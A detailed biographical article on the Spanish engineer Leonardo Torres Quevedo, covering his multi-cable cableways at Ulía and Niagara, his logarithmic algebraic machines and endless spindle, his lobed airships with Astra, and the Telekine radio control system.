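# Leonardo Torres Quevedo: his career as an engineer, his inventions and his work on automatic machines

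## Training, private means and the cableway at Niagara

Leonardo Torres Quevedo (28 December 1852 – 18 December 1936) was a Spanish civil engineer who lived on private means and worked as an inventor. He designed cableways, machines that solve equations, airships, a radio control system, a machine that plays a chess endgame and an electrically operated calculator. In 1914 he published an essay arguing that a machine can do any task whose rules are exactly known, including tasks that people thought needed a mind. The cableway was his first invention, and one still carries passengers over the Niagara River in Canada.

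The following terms apply to Torres Quevedo's later machines, not to his cableways, which are mechanically simpler. By "automaton" he meant a machine that does what a person would do and can sometimes replace one, as opposed to a figure that copies human gestures. An analogue machine represents numbers by continuous quantities, such as the angle of a disc, while a digital machine uses separate states, such as the positions of a switch. An electromechanical device has moving parts controlled by electric currents and electromagnets.

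### Schooling and inheritance

Torres Quevedo came from Santa Cruz de Iguña, a village in the mountains south of Santander in northern Spain. His father was a civil engineer who worked for railway companies, and the family moved with his work. According to ITEFI, the Spanish physics institute that bears the inventor's name, he went to secondary school in Bilbao and then spent two years in Paris at a school of the Christian Brothers. He used the French he learnt there when he later took his inventions to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. When he returned to Bilbao, he lodged with relatives, the Misses Barrenechea, while his parents lived in Andalusia.

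His parents settled in Madrid in 1870, and in 1871 he entered the state school of civil engineering there. While he was a student, the Liberal government fought a civil war against the Carlists, who backed a rival claimant to the throne. When Carlist troops besieged Bilbao, he and his brother Luis joined the volunteers defending the city. He graduated in 1876, fourth in a class of seven.

Graduates of the school had the right to a place on the *escalafón*, the ranked list of engineers in state service, but Torres Quevedo never took his. According to the Real Academia de la Historia, Spain's academy of history, he did railway work for a few months; Vernet, in *Torres Quevedo, Leonardo*, says he drew plans for lines in the south of the country. González de Posada and González Redondo (2004), in *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936). 1a Parte. Las máquinas algébricas*, reprint his own explanation.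 He wrote that by the time his turn came, he knew how little love he had for "the methodical and disciplined work of offices", and he gave up the post "to devote myself to thinking about my own things". He added that he had already caught the inventor's fever.

He could afford the choice because the Misses Barrenechea had made him their heir. His biographer Leopoldo Rodríguez Alcalde judged only that the estate could not have been small for its time. González de Posada and González Redondo consider this independence the most unusual fact of his life, and they compare him with other well-known Spanish civil engineers who left the profession, such as José Echegaray and Eduardo Saavedra. Those men worked in public life and on many subjects, while Torres Quevedo kept to what he called three or four problems, all connected with mechanics. With the money, he could work on them for years without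 an employer's approval, but he still lacked a public willing to ride in what he built.

After a long tour of Italy, France and Switzerland, he went back to the Iguña valley, where he married Luz Polanco in 1885 and lived until 1889. He worked out the cableway there, far from any industrial or scientific centre.

### The multi-cable patent of 1887

People had crossed gorges on ropes long before Torres Quevedo. Travellers in the Andes sat in baskets hung from ropes of vine or cowhide, and Fernández Troyano (2014), in *Los transbordadores y la barquilla de Leonardo Torres Quevedo*, describes such a crossing at Alchipichí, 75 metres wide and 50 metres deep. Mines and quarries had used aerial lines to carry their output since the early eighteenth century. In the type that Torres Quevedo set out to improve, a supporting cable ran between two fixed points and a second cable hauled the car along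 it. The tension in the supporting cable depended on the car's weight and position. An engineer could estimate the maximum tension, but every extra load brought the cable closer to breaking.

In Torres Quevedo's system, several supporting cables run side by side across the gap, each anchored at only one end. The other end passes over pulleys and carries a hanging counterweight, so the cable's tension equals the weight of that counterweight, apart from small effects such as friction. If the car becomes heavier, the tension stays about the same and the car sinks. The counterweights rise to let out the extra length, and the cables slope more steeply, which directs more of their pull upwards. The car stops sinking when the upward part of the pull equals its weight.

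An example with round numbers, leaving out the weight of the cables themselves, makes the gain clear. Take a car of weight W at the middle of a level span. Each of n cables pulls on it from both sides with tension T, at an angle θ below the horizontal. The car is in balance when

2 × n × T × sin θ = W

With four cables at 5 tonnes each and a car of 4 tonnes, sin θ is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1, so the cables slope at about 5.7 degrees. If one cable breaks, sin θ becomes 4 ÷ 30 and the slope increases to about 7.7 degrees, but the tension in each of the other three cables is still 5 tonnes. On a span of 200 metres, the car would settle about 3.4 metres lower and the three remaining counterweights would rise by about 80 centimetres.

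If the cables were instead fixed at both ends and did not stretch, their slope could not change. After one broke, the other three would have to hold the car at the same angle of 5.7 degrees, which would take 6.7 tonnes of tension in each, a third more than before. Real cables stretch a little, which would reduce this increase but not eliminate it. The example assumes that the car is at rest. For a few seconds after a break, the car would drop and bounce, and the tension would swing above and below its steady value.

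The counterweights thus made it possible to know the margin of safety, and because the system used several cables, no single break could drop the car. Torres Quevedo applied for the Spanish patent, number 7348, in September 1887 under the title "A system of aerial funicular way with multiple wires". The Oficina Española de Patentes y Marcas' *Patentes de Invención de Don Leonardo Torres Quevedo* lists its extensions to the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Austria and Italy.

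In the patent he compared the car's frame to a bicycle wheel. Stays fan out from a central point down to the cabin, and spokes run from the same point up to an arch whose ends carry the running wheels. More stays connect the edges of the cabin to those wheels and stop the cabin from swinging.

### Trials in Iguña and refusal in Switzerland

He built his first line in 1885 at Portolín, the hamlet where he lived. It was about 200 metres long with a drop of 40 metres, the passenger sat in a chair, and a pair of cows supplied the power. Fernández Troyano dates this trial to 1887, the year of the patent, and the Real Academia de la Historia also dates the first tests to that year, so the 1885 date is open to doubt. A second, larger line crossed the River León in the same valley. It had an engine and carried only goods. ITEFI gives it a span of two kilometres, but Fernández Troyano warns that writers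 have assumed this figure because the worked example in the patent has that length.

Switzerland seemed the natural market because rack railways already took tourists up the Rigi and Mount Pilatus. Torres Quevedo proposed a cableway at Klimsenhorn on Pilatus, took out a Swiss patent in 1889 and travelled to Switzerland in 1890 to win support. The Swiss engineers turned him down, and the press printed mocking remarks and caricatures.

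Fernández Troyano points to a limit in the design for high mountains. On a steep cable, the cabin has to hang from a pivot so that its floor stays level and the car does not bend the cable with a twisting force. The cabin in the patent was fixed rigidly to its wheels. He thinks Torres Quevedo could have solved this by removing the edge stays, which would have let the cabin hang freely from the centre of the wheel-shaped frame, and suspects he added them for fear of swinging. This limit can hardly explain the refusal, however, because the example Torres Quevedo showed the Swiss dropped 280 metres over 2,000, a slope the rigid car could manage.

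The failure hurt him, and he put the cableway aside and turned to his algebraic machines, which solve equations with gears. The first public line opened seventeen years after the Swiss journey.

### Mount Ulía

Torres Quevedo gained new backing in 1906, when a group of Bilbao businessmen and engineers founded the Sociedad de Estudios y Obras de Ingeniería (Society for Engineering Studies and Works) to test his inventions and put them into practice. Aramberri and González Redondo, in *Innovación y Tecnología*, compare it to a venture capital firm. Its leader, Valentín Gorbeña, had known Torres Quevedo since their school days in Paris, and the shareholders came from banking, mining, industry and shipping.

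The society built its trial line in a pleasure park on Mount Ulía, above the seaside city of San Sebastián. The work took about four months and cost little more than 50,000 pesetas. The line opened on 30 September 1907. It ran 280 metres over a hollow, and a 12-horsepower electric motor drove the hauling cable. Fernández Troyano gives a rise of 28 metres and a cabin for 14 people, while Aramberri and González Redondo give a rise of 24 metres and room for 18.

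The car ran on twelve wheels over six supporting cables, and Torres Quevedo provided brakes in case the hauling cable broke. The cabin was rigid, and the supporting cables were level at the lower station but sloped at 20 per cent at the upper one, so he mounted the cabin at a tilt of 10 per cent to the cables. The floor then leaned 10 per cent one way at the bottom and 10 per cent the other way at the top, which passengers could tolerate.

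The Ulía cableway was popular. In October 1907 nearly 40 per cent of the visitors who reached the park by tram also rode the cableway, and in its first seven summer seasons it carried more than 60,000 people without an accident. Ulía lost visitors after a rival amusement park opened across the bay on Mount Igueldo in 1912. The tram and the cableway both stopped in 1917, when the park's operator lost the gas supply for its generator.

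Fernández Troyano calls Ulía the first cableway for passengers, as do Aramberri and González Redondo. Given the Andean baskets, this can be true only of modern, mechanically driven lines open to the public. Aramberri and González Redondo also say Ulía opened the way for the lines that followed from 1908 at the Wetterhorn in Switzerland, in the Tyrol, at Chamonix and in Rio de Janeiro. Their only evidence for this influence is that those lines came after Ulía.

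### The Spanish Aerocar

The backers of the Ulía line saw it as a cheap test for a larger project, and in 1911 they began negotiating for a line at Niagara Falls. They first wanted to cross close to the falls, but the rules forbade anything that would spoil the view, and a crossing at the main cascade would have needed one station in Canada and another in the United States, with border controls at each. They moved the project about four kilometres downstream to the Whirlpool, where the river turns so sharply that both stations could stand on Canadian soil. Even so, the car crosses the border four times on a return trip.

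The group obtained the concession in 1913 and in July 1914 set up The Niagara Spanish Aerocar Company Limited, with a capital of 110,000 dollars and a planned term of 20 years. Many of the Bilbao circle, including Gorbeña, were shareholders. Torres Quevedo's son Gonzalo, also a civil engineer, directed the construction, which began in 1915. Permits, travel and long stays in Canada raised the cost to about 90,000 Canadian dollars, according to Aramberri and González Redondo. A visitors' guide, Niagara Falls Info's *The Spanish Aero Car*, gives the cost as 120,000 dollars, without a breakdown.

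The cableway was officially inaugurated on 8 August 1916 and opened to the public the next day, according to the Canadian Society for Civil Engineering's *The Whirlpool (Spanish) Aero Car*, which dates the first test to 15 February. Vernet gives the opening date as 10 February 1916, which probably refers to the tests.

Published lengths for the Niagara cableway range from 520 metres (CSCE) to 580 metres (Vernet, and Aramberri and González Redondo). The best figure is 550 metres, from Fernández Troyano, a civil engineer who also gives the full data for the cables. The present operator advertises 3,500 feet, which makes sense only as the round trip. Half of that is 533 metres, close to Fernández Troyano's figure.

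| Feature of the Spanish Aerocar | Figure |
|---|---|
| Span | 550 m, with 1 m between the heights of the two ends |
| Supporting cables | six, each 25 mm thick |
| Tension in each cable | 9 tonnes |
| Safety factor of the cables | 4.6 |
| Capacity | 45 passengers: 24 seated, 21 standing |
| Sag | 21 m unloaded, 30 m with 45 passengers |
| Speed | 7.2 km/h, or about five minutes for a crossing |

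A safety factor of 4.6 means that each cable could bear 4.6 times its working tension, or roughly 41 tonnes, before breaking. The counterweights hold the tension at 9 tonnes whether the car is full or empty, so a heavier load only makes the cables sag more. On an ordinary line, the safety factor would fall as passengers boarded. For a car at mid-span, the added sag is roughly the added load times the span, divided by four times the total tension. Forty-five people of 78 kilograms weigh about 3.5 tonnes, and 3.5 × 550 ÷ (4 × 54) comes to 8.9 metres, close to the recorded difference of 9 metres.

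The cableway did poor business at first because the First World War kept visitors away. Takings grew only after 1920, and the crash of 1929 reduced them again. The 20-year concession ended in 1933, and the Spanish Civil War then cut the shareholders off from their Canadian company, but the car kept running. Aramberri and González Redondo report that the company's assets went to the Niagara Parks Commission, the public body that runs the parkland along the river, in 1960. According to Niagara Falls Info, however, the cableway was sold to a private buyer, A. Blake Robertson, in 1961 and to the commission in 1968.

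Torres Quevedo went on planning cableways, including one of more than 1,600 metres across the bay of San Sebastián. A French firm quoted a price for the cables in 1921, but nobody built the line. In 1919 he had written that such lines did not suit heavy, constant traffic and would be profitable only in rugged country that tourists visited.

The Spanish Aerocar still runs at Niagara, from April to November according to its operator, Niagara Parks. The operator's page, *Whirlpool Aero Car*, reports more than 100,000 riders a year and lists opening hours for 8 November 2026. The car now has a roof, and 24 wheels instead of the original twelve. In the winter of 2023 it went to a workshop in Québec for new mechanical parts and a copy of its yellow arch, made to Torres Quevedo's design.

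## The algebraic machines and his standing in the academies

Torres Quevedo spent most of the 1890s on his algebraic machines, all of them analogue. They brought him recognition in Madrid and Paris several years before the public rode in any of his cableways.

### A machine as an equation

Torres Quevedo used the hands of a clock as an example of a mechanism that enforces an equation in the address he gave on joining the Madrid Academy of Sciences. If the hour hand turns through an angle x and the minute hand through an angle y, the gears ensure that y = 12x, whether the clock's motor drives the minute hand or someone pushes it with a finger. The Academy published the address as *Discursos leídos ante la Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales* (1901), under a longer form of his surname, Torres y Quevedo.

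In the address, he defined a machine as an instrument that links several moving parts and imposes relations between the distances or angles they travel. The French physicist André-Marie Ampère had defined it as an instrument that changes the direction and speed of a given motion. Ampère's definition suits a factory, where one engine drives everything, but Torres Quevedo wanted to include machines with several independent motions. For example, in an epicyclic gear train, the kind in a car's differential, two shafts turn through angles x and y, and a third turns through their sum, z = x + y.

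To solve an equation on paper, a mathematician tries to rearrange it to isolate the unknown, which is possible only in some simple cases. A machine that enforces the equation makes this unnecessary. The operator sets the known quantities and turns the disc for the unknown until the disc for the result shows the required value. The disc for the unknown then shows a root, a value that satisfies the equation.

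Equations also describe other physical processes. The time a pendulum takes to swing is proportional to the square root of its length, so one could calculate square roots with a pendulum of adjustable length. Torres Quevedo dismissed such devices as impractical, because nobody could measure pressures, temperatures or magnetic fields accurately enough. He relied on gears, whose action depends only on their shape.

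### Discs that turn by logarithms

The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. In the algebraic machines, each quantity has a disc that turns in proportion to its logarithm. Eduardo Saavedra, who examined the first design for the Madrid Academy, named these devices arithmophores. The disc carries a scale from 1 to 10, and a counter records full turns. Each full turn multiplies the quantity by ten, so 2, 20 and 200 share one mark on the disc but have different turn counts. Thirty turns are enough for numbers of thirty digits.

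The logarithmic scale also keeps the relative error constant. A slip of one thousandth of a turn changes the reading by about 0.23 per cent, whether the number is 2 or 2 billion.

An equation such as x³ + 2x = 12 consists of terms, each with a coefficient A and a power n of the unknown. For any term,

log(A × xⁿ) = log A + n × log x

Gears with a ratio of n to 1 multiply the angle of the x disc by n, and an epicyclic train adds the angle for log A. The operator changes the exponent by swapping a few gears.

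Earlier inventors had tried to represent algebraic expressions with moving parts. Ernest Stamm, an engineer who studied automatic looms, published a general theory in 1863, and Federico Guarducci, an Italian engineer, simplified Stamm's scheme in 1892. Their designs used rollers that drove one another by friction, and Thomas, in *A Short Account on Leonardo Torres' Endless Spindle*, attributes their inaccuracy to the slipping of such rollers. Torres Quevedo used toothed gears throughout. He also insisted on parts that could keep turning in either direction, so that no quantity would run off the end of its scale.

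Thomas thinks Torres Quevedo did not know of this earlier work before 1893. García Santesmases writes in *Leonardo Torres Quevedo* that he studied the literature exhaustively before every project, which fits poorly with Thomas's view. Both agree that the part that performs addition was his own invention.

### The endless spindle

Logarithms make multiplication easy and addition hard, because no simple gearing turns log u and log v into log(u + v). Torres Quevedo began by taking v out as a factor:

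log(u + v) = log v + log(1 + 10^V), where V = log u − log v

Epicyclic trains can find V and add log v at the end. He invented the endless spindle for the remaining step, turning V into log(1 + 10^V).

To solve x³ + 2x = 12, for example, the operator turns the x disc until the sum of u = x³ and v = 2x reads 12.

| x | log u | log v | V | log(1 + 10^V) | log(u + v) | Sum shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
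| 1 | 0 | 0.301 | −0.301 | 0.176 | 0.477 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.602 | 0.301 | 0.477 | 1.079 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.806 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.954 | 1.857 | 72 |

At x = 2 the terms are 8 and 4, and the sum disc stands at 1.079, the logarithm of 12, so the root is 2. The disc moves continuously, so the operator would find a root of 2.37 in the same way.

The spindle's input shaft turns in proportion to V, and the gear ratio between it and the output shaft has to change as V changes. When u is much smaller than v, adding u makes almost no difference, so the output should stand nearly still while the input turns. Gears cannot do this, because a ratio of zero would need a wheel with no radius. According to Thomas, Torres Quevedo avoided the problem by designing the spindle to produce mV + log(1 + 10^V), where m is a fixed number, and using an epicyclic train to subtract mV.

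With equal scales on both shafts, the output then turns m + u/(u + v) times as fast as the input. If m is 0.5, the ratio is close to 0.5 when u is negligible and close to 1.5 when v is negligible. At the root in the example, the ratio is 0.5 + 8/12, or about 1.17.

To vary the ratio, one gear's working radius has to grow as the other's shrinks. If the shafts were 10 centimetres apart and the gears touched directly, the input radius would grow from 3.3 to 6 centimetres while the output radius fell from 6.7 to 4. A flat gear with a changing radius like this is a spiral, and two flat spirals would collide. Torres Quevedo therefore stretched each spiral along its shaft into a toothed helix. A small idle wheel between the helices carries the motion across and keeps them apart. As the shafts turn, the place where the teeth mesh moves along the helices, and the ratio changes smoothly.

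The ratio hardly changes when V is far from 0 in either direction. Ordinary round gears can supply a constant ratio there for any number of turns, which makes the spindle "endless".

The shape of the helices is a close approximation. Torres Quevedo apparently could not solve the exact equations for the two profiles, so he assumed that the radius changes very little as the shaft turns. A designer can make the resulting error as small as necessary by choosing suitable scales.

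The painter Joaquín Sorolla included the spindle in his 1917 portrait of Torres Quevedo, as the Torres Quevedo Museum's *The Birth of Computing* shows.

### Negative terms and complex roots

Logarithmic discs cannot show zero or negative numbers. For an equation with terms of both signs, Torres Quevedo put the positive terms on the top of a fraction and the negative terms, with their signs reversed, on the bottom. The equation x³ + 2x − 12 = 0 becomes (x³ + 2x) ÷ 12 = 1, and the operator looks for values of x at which the fraction equals 1. To find negative roots, the operator reverses the sign of every term with an odd power and looks for positive roots of the result. In the example this gives −x³ − 2x − 12 = 0, which no positive x can satisfy, so the original equation has no negative root.

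A cubic equation has three roots, and the other two are the complex numbers −1 + √5 i and −1 − √5 i, where i is the square root of −1. A complex number corresponds to a point on a plane, with a distance and a direction from zero. Torres Quevedo represented the number by a button that slides along a pivoting ruler. A scale on the ruler gives the distance and a graduated circle gives the direction.

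His simplest example used two such rulers, one for a number z and one for its square root w. The linkage gives the w ruler half the angle of the z ruler and sets the w button at the square root of the z button's distance. If the z button travels once around zero and returns to its starting point, the w ruler turns only 180 degrees and points to the other square root. The z button cannot pass through zero, because the linkage reaches a dead point there.

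Torres Quevedo built a demonstration machine to solve x² − px + q = 0, in which p and q could be complex. It gave both roots at once, and observers could watch them change places. He admitted that the machine had some practical defects.

### The eight-term machine

The largest algebraic machine handles a fraction with five terms in the numerator and three in the denominator. Each coefficient has its own disc, as do x and the value of the fraction. One spindle adds two quantities, so a sum of five terms takes four spindles and a sum of three takes two. To leave a term out, the operator gives it a tiny coefficient. Thomas and the museum describe it as a machine for polynomials of degree eight, but a complete polynomial of that degree has nine terms, so at least one would have to be missing.

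In 1901 Torres y Quevedo hoped the error in the fraction would not exceed three or four hundredths, and he thought careful construction could reduce it much further. He began building the machine in 1910 and finished it in 1920, by which time he had moved on to electromechanical calculators. Thomas gives its precision as about one part in a thousand.

The error in a root also depends on how quickly the fraction changes with x. In the example, an error of 3 per cent in the sum would move the root from 2 to about 2.03, while an error of one part in a thousand would move it by less than 0.001. Torres Quevedo argued that engineers rarely had data good enough to need greater accuracy, and that when they did, they could use the machine's answer as a starting point for calculation by hand.

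Thomas also reports that the finished machine could find complex roots. The 1901 design was for real roots only, and Thomas mentions "proper modifications" without describing them.

The address also contained a plan for a machine for differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. In it, a small wheel rests on a turning disc and turns faster the farther it sits from the centre, so its distance from the centre represents the rate of change. Torres Quevedo presented a machine of this type, the integrator, in Paris in 1911. It relied on rolling contact, which he had ruled out for the algebraic machines.

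### The reports from Madrid and Paris

In 1893 Torres Quevedo sent the Spanish government a memoir on the algebraic machines and asked for financial help. The public works department consulted the Madrid Academy, and Saavedra wrote a favourable report in January 1894. According to González de Posada and González Redondo, this report established Torres Quevedo's reputation in Spain. Saavedra knew of no precedent for the endless spindle, and he urged Torres Quevedo to work towards a machine that would give every root, real and complex, in a single movement. In December 1894 the department agreed to pay for the memoir's publication and for a trip abroad to prepare the final design.

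The memoir came out in Bilbao in June 1895. That year Torres Quevedo presented a French version to the Academy of Sciences in Paris and to a scientific congress in Bordeaux. He took a demonstration model with him and asked workshops what a better machine would cost. Maurice d'Ocagne, a French engineer who specialised in methods of calculation, wrote about the machines in 1896. He later called Torres Quevedo the most prodigious inventor of their time.

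In February 1900 Torres Quevedo gave the Paris Academy a second memoir, *Machines à calculer*, with the plans for the eight-term machine. He also showed several models, including one that found the real roots of three-term equations. The Academy asked the engineer Marcel Deprez and the mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Paul Appell to judge the work, and they reported on 2 April. They credited him with a "theoretical, general and complete" solution to the problem of constructing algebraic and transcendental relations by machines, and with building easy-to-use machines for certain types of equation that often occur in practice. Transcendental relations, such as logarithms and sines, cannot be expressed by ordinary algebraic equations. On the committee's recommendation, the Academy published the memoir in its series for scholars who were not members.

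In their verdict, "general" describes the theory. The eight-term machine still existed only as drawings, and Torres Quevedo expected practical results only in the simplest cases. Francisco de Paula Arrillaga, who replied to his Madrid address, pointed out that Deprez had once devised his own algebraic machine and had not mentioned it in the report.

Complicated gearing is hard to show in ordinary drawings. In 1906 Torres Quevedo proposed a system of symbols for describing machines. García Santesmases explains that the symbols identified parts that the main drawing showed poorly, so a draughtsman did not need extra views and sections. Delegates from several academies discussed the system in Vienna in 1907 but did not adopt it.

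### Academies and honours

Torres Quevedo entered the Madrid Academy of Sciences on 19 May 1901. He told the members he had neglected so much of science that he could hardly ever be of use to them. Five weeks later he became secretary of the section for exact sciences. He headed that section from 1924 and was president of the Academy from 1928 to 1934.

The Royal Spanish Academy, which oversees the Spanish language, admitted him in October 1920. He did not much like literary work, and Vernet, in *Torres Quevedo, Leonardo*, quotes him as calling writing "a form of martyrdom". The Paris Academy of Sciences made him a corresponding member in its mechanics section in June 1920 and, in June 1927, a foreign associate, a position only twelve people could hold at a time.

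Published dates for some of his decorations differ by a year or two. González de Posada and González Redondo give the most precise list, usually to the day, and it includes these awards:

| Award | Date |
|---|---|
| Grand Cross of Alfonso XII | October 1906 |
| Echegaray Medal, Madrid Academy of Sciences | March 1916 |
| Parville Prize, Paris Academy of Sciences | November 1916 |
| Grand Cross of Charles III | December 1919 |
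| Grand Cross of Saint James of the Sword, Portugal | October 1921 |
| Commander of the Legion of Honour, France | March 1922 |
| Honorary doctorate, University of Paris | 1923 |
| Honorary doctorate, University of Coimbra | May 1925 |
| Honorary inspector general of the Spanish civil engineering corps | November 1926 |
| Sash of the Order of the Republic, Spain | April 1934 |

Fifty years after he graduated, Torres Quevedo received the title of inspector general from the state corps whose ranked list he had declined to join.

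He also became president of the Spanish Society of Physics and Chemistry in December 1919 and of the Spanish Mathematical Society a year later. González de Posada and González Redondo judge that he accepted such presidencies as honours and gave almost no attention to running the societies. The mathematical society's records support this judgment, since he chaired two meetings in January 1921 and no others until February 1924, when the members made him honorary president and chose a successor. He was more willing to receive visitors from France, and in April 1919 he welcomed the mathematician Jacques Hadamard and two colleagues, the first foreign scientists to visit Spain after the First World War. He kept out of politics and turned down an offer to become minister of public works.

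## Airships, radio control and the turn to automation

After he joined the Madrid Academy of Sciences in 1901, Torres Quevedo put the algebraic machines aside and began to design airships. Test flights killed people, so he designed the Telekine, a radio control system that could work an airship's engines and rudder with nobody on board. Historians have found no airship flight that it controlled, but building it taught him to use electromechanical devices, which led him to automation.

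### An airship stiffened by its own gas

Airship builders around 1900 had three ways to keep a gas-filled envelope in shape. Rigid airships, such as those of Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin in Germany, have a full frame, which makes them hard to transport and easy to damage. Non-rigid airships, such as those of the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, rely on gas pressure. They pack away easily, but the weight of the engines and gondola can bend them. Semi-rigid airships have a stiff beam or keel along the envelope.

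Torres Quevedo put the airship's beam inside the envelope. His French patent of May 1902 describes a beam of triangular section. *En torno al «Astra-Torres XIV», el «autómata ajedrecista» y los Ensayos* (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2013) lists its parts as metal bars, rope stays and porous canvas, with a flat metal keel below. The envelope joined the beam along three edges and bulged outwards between them, forming three lobes, one above and two below. Most of the rigging was inside, out of the wind, and the gondola could hang close to the envelope. *Los dirigibles de Torres Quevedo en la aeronáutica francesa* (González Redondo and Redondo Alvarado, 2008) points out that he concentrated on stability while most other inventors were still working on propulsion.

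The 1902 design still needed metal. In January 1904 he suggested removing every rigid part, and his Spanish patent of July 1906 has a beam of cords alone. Cords cannot resist being squeezed, so the gas has to keep them tight. Its pressure pushes the lobes outwards, the fabric pulls on the edges, and the edges pull on the cords. For a lobe of radius r, with gas at a pressure p above that of the outside air, the fabric's pull on each metre of edge is

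T = p × r

With round numbers of 300 pascals and 2 metres, T is 600 newtons, about the weight of 60 kilograms. When the gondola's weight bends the airship, some cords lose part of their tension, but the beam stays stiff as long as none goes slack.

Writers classify his airships differently. Pérez-Yuste (2008), in *Early Developments of Wireless Remote Control*, calls the design semi-rigid, while the abstract of Gonzalez Redondo's *Leonardo Torres Quevedo, 1902-1908. The Foundations for 100 Years of Airship Design* (2008) lists the later French-built series as non-rigid. "Semi-rigid" fits the 1902 design, which has bars and a keel, while "non-rigid" fits the all-cord design of 1906 and the airships based on it, because they collapse when deflated. González Redondo and Redondo Alvarado prefer "autorigid", which refers to how the gas stiffens the cords.

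### Guadalajara and the break with the Army

The academies in Paris and Madrid both reported favourably on the 1902 design, and the Spanish government asked the Army to consider it. Colonel Pedro Vives, who ran the military balloon park at Guadalajara, near Madrid, advised against taking part. *Ciencia aeronáutica y milicia* (González Redondo and González de Posada, 2002) prints his letter of October 1902. He thought airships would always have limited uses, and he feared another expensive failure like Isaac Peral's submarine, which he thought had had a much better chance of success.

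The Ministry of Public Works took up the project instead. On 4 January 1904 it founded the Centre for Aeronautical Research to study air navigation and the remote control of motors, with Torres Quevedo as director and a budget of 200,000 pesetas for the year, about four times what the Ulía cableway later cost. Torres Quevedo rented the Beti-Jai, a court in Madrid for the Basque ball game pelota, as a workshop.

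Captain Alfredo Kindelán, a military engineer with three years' experience of balloons, joined the Centre in March 1905. That summer he began building an envelope of 640 cubic metres. In 1906 the Army agreed to lend its ground and soldiers at Guadalajara, provided the Centre paid all the costs. The airship flew there on 12 and 13 September 1907 with its engines running and nobody on board, while soldiers guided it with ropes. Its fabric leaked too much gas for the trials to continue, so Kindelán reused the cord beam in a new envelope of 950 cubic metres.

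The second airship flew on 14 June 1908 and again from 8 to 11 July. The size of the ground limited each run to 300 metres. Soldiers ran alongside holding slack ropes, and the ground crew stopped the engines by cutting the ignition through a long cable. On the last night, in still air, the airship carried one man at a time, including Vives, Kindelán and Torres Quevedo. The trials were meant to show that it could keep its shape and fly steadily, and it did both, but nobody on board steered it and it never flew free of the ropes.

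The partnership then ended in a quarrel over credit. A French magazine had presented the airship as Kindelán's in 1906, and a Spanish military newspaper called it "the Kindelán airship" in 1907, although Kindelán himself asked for a correction. In July 1908 Torres Quevedo read an official Army report that again credited his ideas to Kindelán. After several days of argument, a signed statement of 22 July established that by March 1905, when Kindelán arrived, Torres Quevedo had already invented the three-lobed envelope, the cord beam and the suspension of the gondola, but had not yet worked out the propulsion. The archives show that the airship was a project of the Ministry of Public Works and first flew in 1907, whereas García Santesmases writes that the two men built it for the Army in 1905.

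Torres Quevedo left Guadalajara in September 1908. A month later, Vives and Kindelán ordered a different type of airship from the French manufacturer Astra. They named it *España*. It leaked, had repeated accidents and made only a few short flights before its service ended in 1913.

### Astra and the First World War

Torres Quevedo also went to Astra, whose director, Edouard Surcouf, had advised him on materials since 1901. In April 1909 he began moving his airship to a hangar outside Paris that he rented from the company. It flew there on 23 October with two men on board, until the gondola caught a telegraph wire. González Redondo and Redondo Alvarado call this a small accident. *The First Wireless Remote-Control* (Pérez Yuste and Salazar Palma, 2004) says that both men were badly hurt. It dates the flight to October 1908, but that date must be wrong because the airship was still in Spain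 then.

The flight persuaded Astra to buy the rights for every country except Spain. Under the contract of 12 February 1910, the company paid all development costs and owed Torres Quevedo three francs for each cubic metre of airship it built and sold. The first airship, Astra-Torres No. 1, began its trials in February 1911 and won a prize for the fastest airship over 100 kilometres. Astra soon gave up its older designs. In 1913 the Astra-Torres XIV, which the British Admiralty had ordered, set a world speed record for airships of 83.2 kilometres per hour.

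The contract rates and the published volumes give these royalties:

| Airship | Volume | Royalty per cubic metre | Royalty per airship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-Torres No. 1 (1911) | 1,590 m³ | 3 francs | 4,770 francs |
| Astra-Torres XIV (1913) | 8,300 m³ | 3 francs | 24,900 francs |
| British Coastal class | 4,810 m³ | none | none |
| French AT-1 to AT-4 (1917) | 6,300 m³ | 1.5 francs | 9,450 francs |

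Torres Quevedo earned nothing from Britain's Coastal airships because his British patent had lapsed when nobody paid the annual fees. Britain built 34 of them, which would have brought him about 490,000 francs at the original royalty rate. He halved the rate before the French Navy placed its wartime orders.

The French Army had used its few Astra-Torres airships over the land front, where they made easy targets. It lost one in October 1915 and another in February 1917. The airships did better at sea, where the British Navy used them to escort convoys and hunt submarines, work that aeroplanes could not yet do. The French Navy bought a Coastal as a model for its own series, and one of that series, the AT-6, made the first airship crossing of the Mediterranean in November 1917.

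González de Posada and González Redondo count more than 60 airships of Torres Quevedo's type in Britain, more than 20 in France, six in the United States, four in Russia and one in Japan. The British and Russian figures overlap, since the four Russian airships came from the 34 British Coastals. The Japanese Navy bought its airship only in 1922.

In 1911 Torres Quevedo invented a mooring mast with a pivoting top, which holds an airship by the bow and lets it swing with the wind. His last airship project, the semi-rigid *Hispania* of 1919, was intended for transatlantic flights but was never built.

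### How the Telekine carries out an order

Torres Quevedo applied for a French patent on the Telekine on 10 December 1902 and showed it to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 3 August 1903. The demonstration model was a box with a propeller and a rudder. In his note to the Academy, he proposed using the Telekine to test airships cheaply and without danger, and to steer torpedoes. González de Posada and González Redondo (2005) quote the note in *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936). 2a Parte. Automática, máquinas analíticas*.

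The transmitter was an ordinary wireless telegraph, which could only send a pulse or stay silent. Torres Quevedo gave each order a number and sent that number of pulses. On the vehicle, the antenna fed a coherer, a device that conducts electricity much better when a radio wave reaches it. Each pulse let current through the coherer to an electromagnet, which moved a rotary switch forward one step.

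Without a further device, the switch would have set off order 1 and order 2 on its way to order 3. Torres Quevedo added a delayed contact, which closes the circuit only after the pulses have stopped. The chosen circuit then powers a servomotor, a motor that moves a part such as a rudder to a set position. Suppose that three pulses mean "rudder to the right":

| Event | Position of the switch | Result |
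|---|---|---|
| First pulse | 1 | The delayed contact stays open |
| Second pulse | 2 | The delayed contact stays open |
| Third pulse | 3 | The delayed contact stays open |
| A pause longer than the gap between pulses | 3 | The contact closes, and a battery on board drives the rudder motor |
| The rudder reaches its position | Back to 0 | The battery disconnects, and the switch is ready for a new order |

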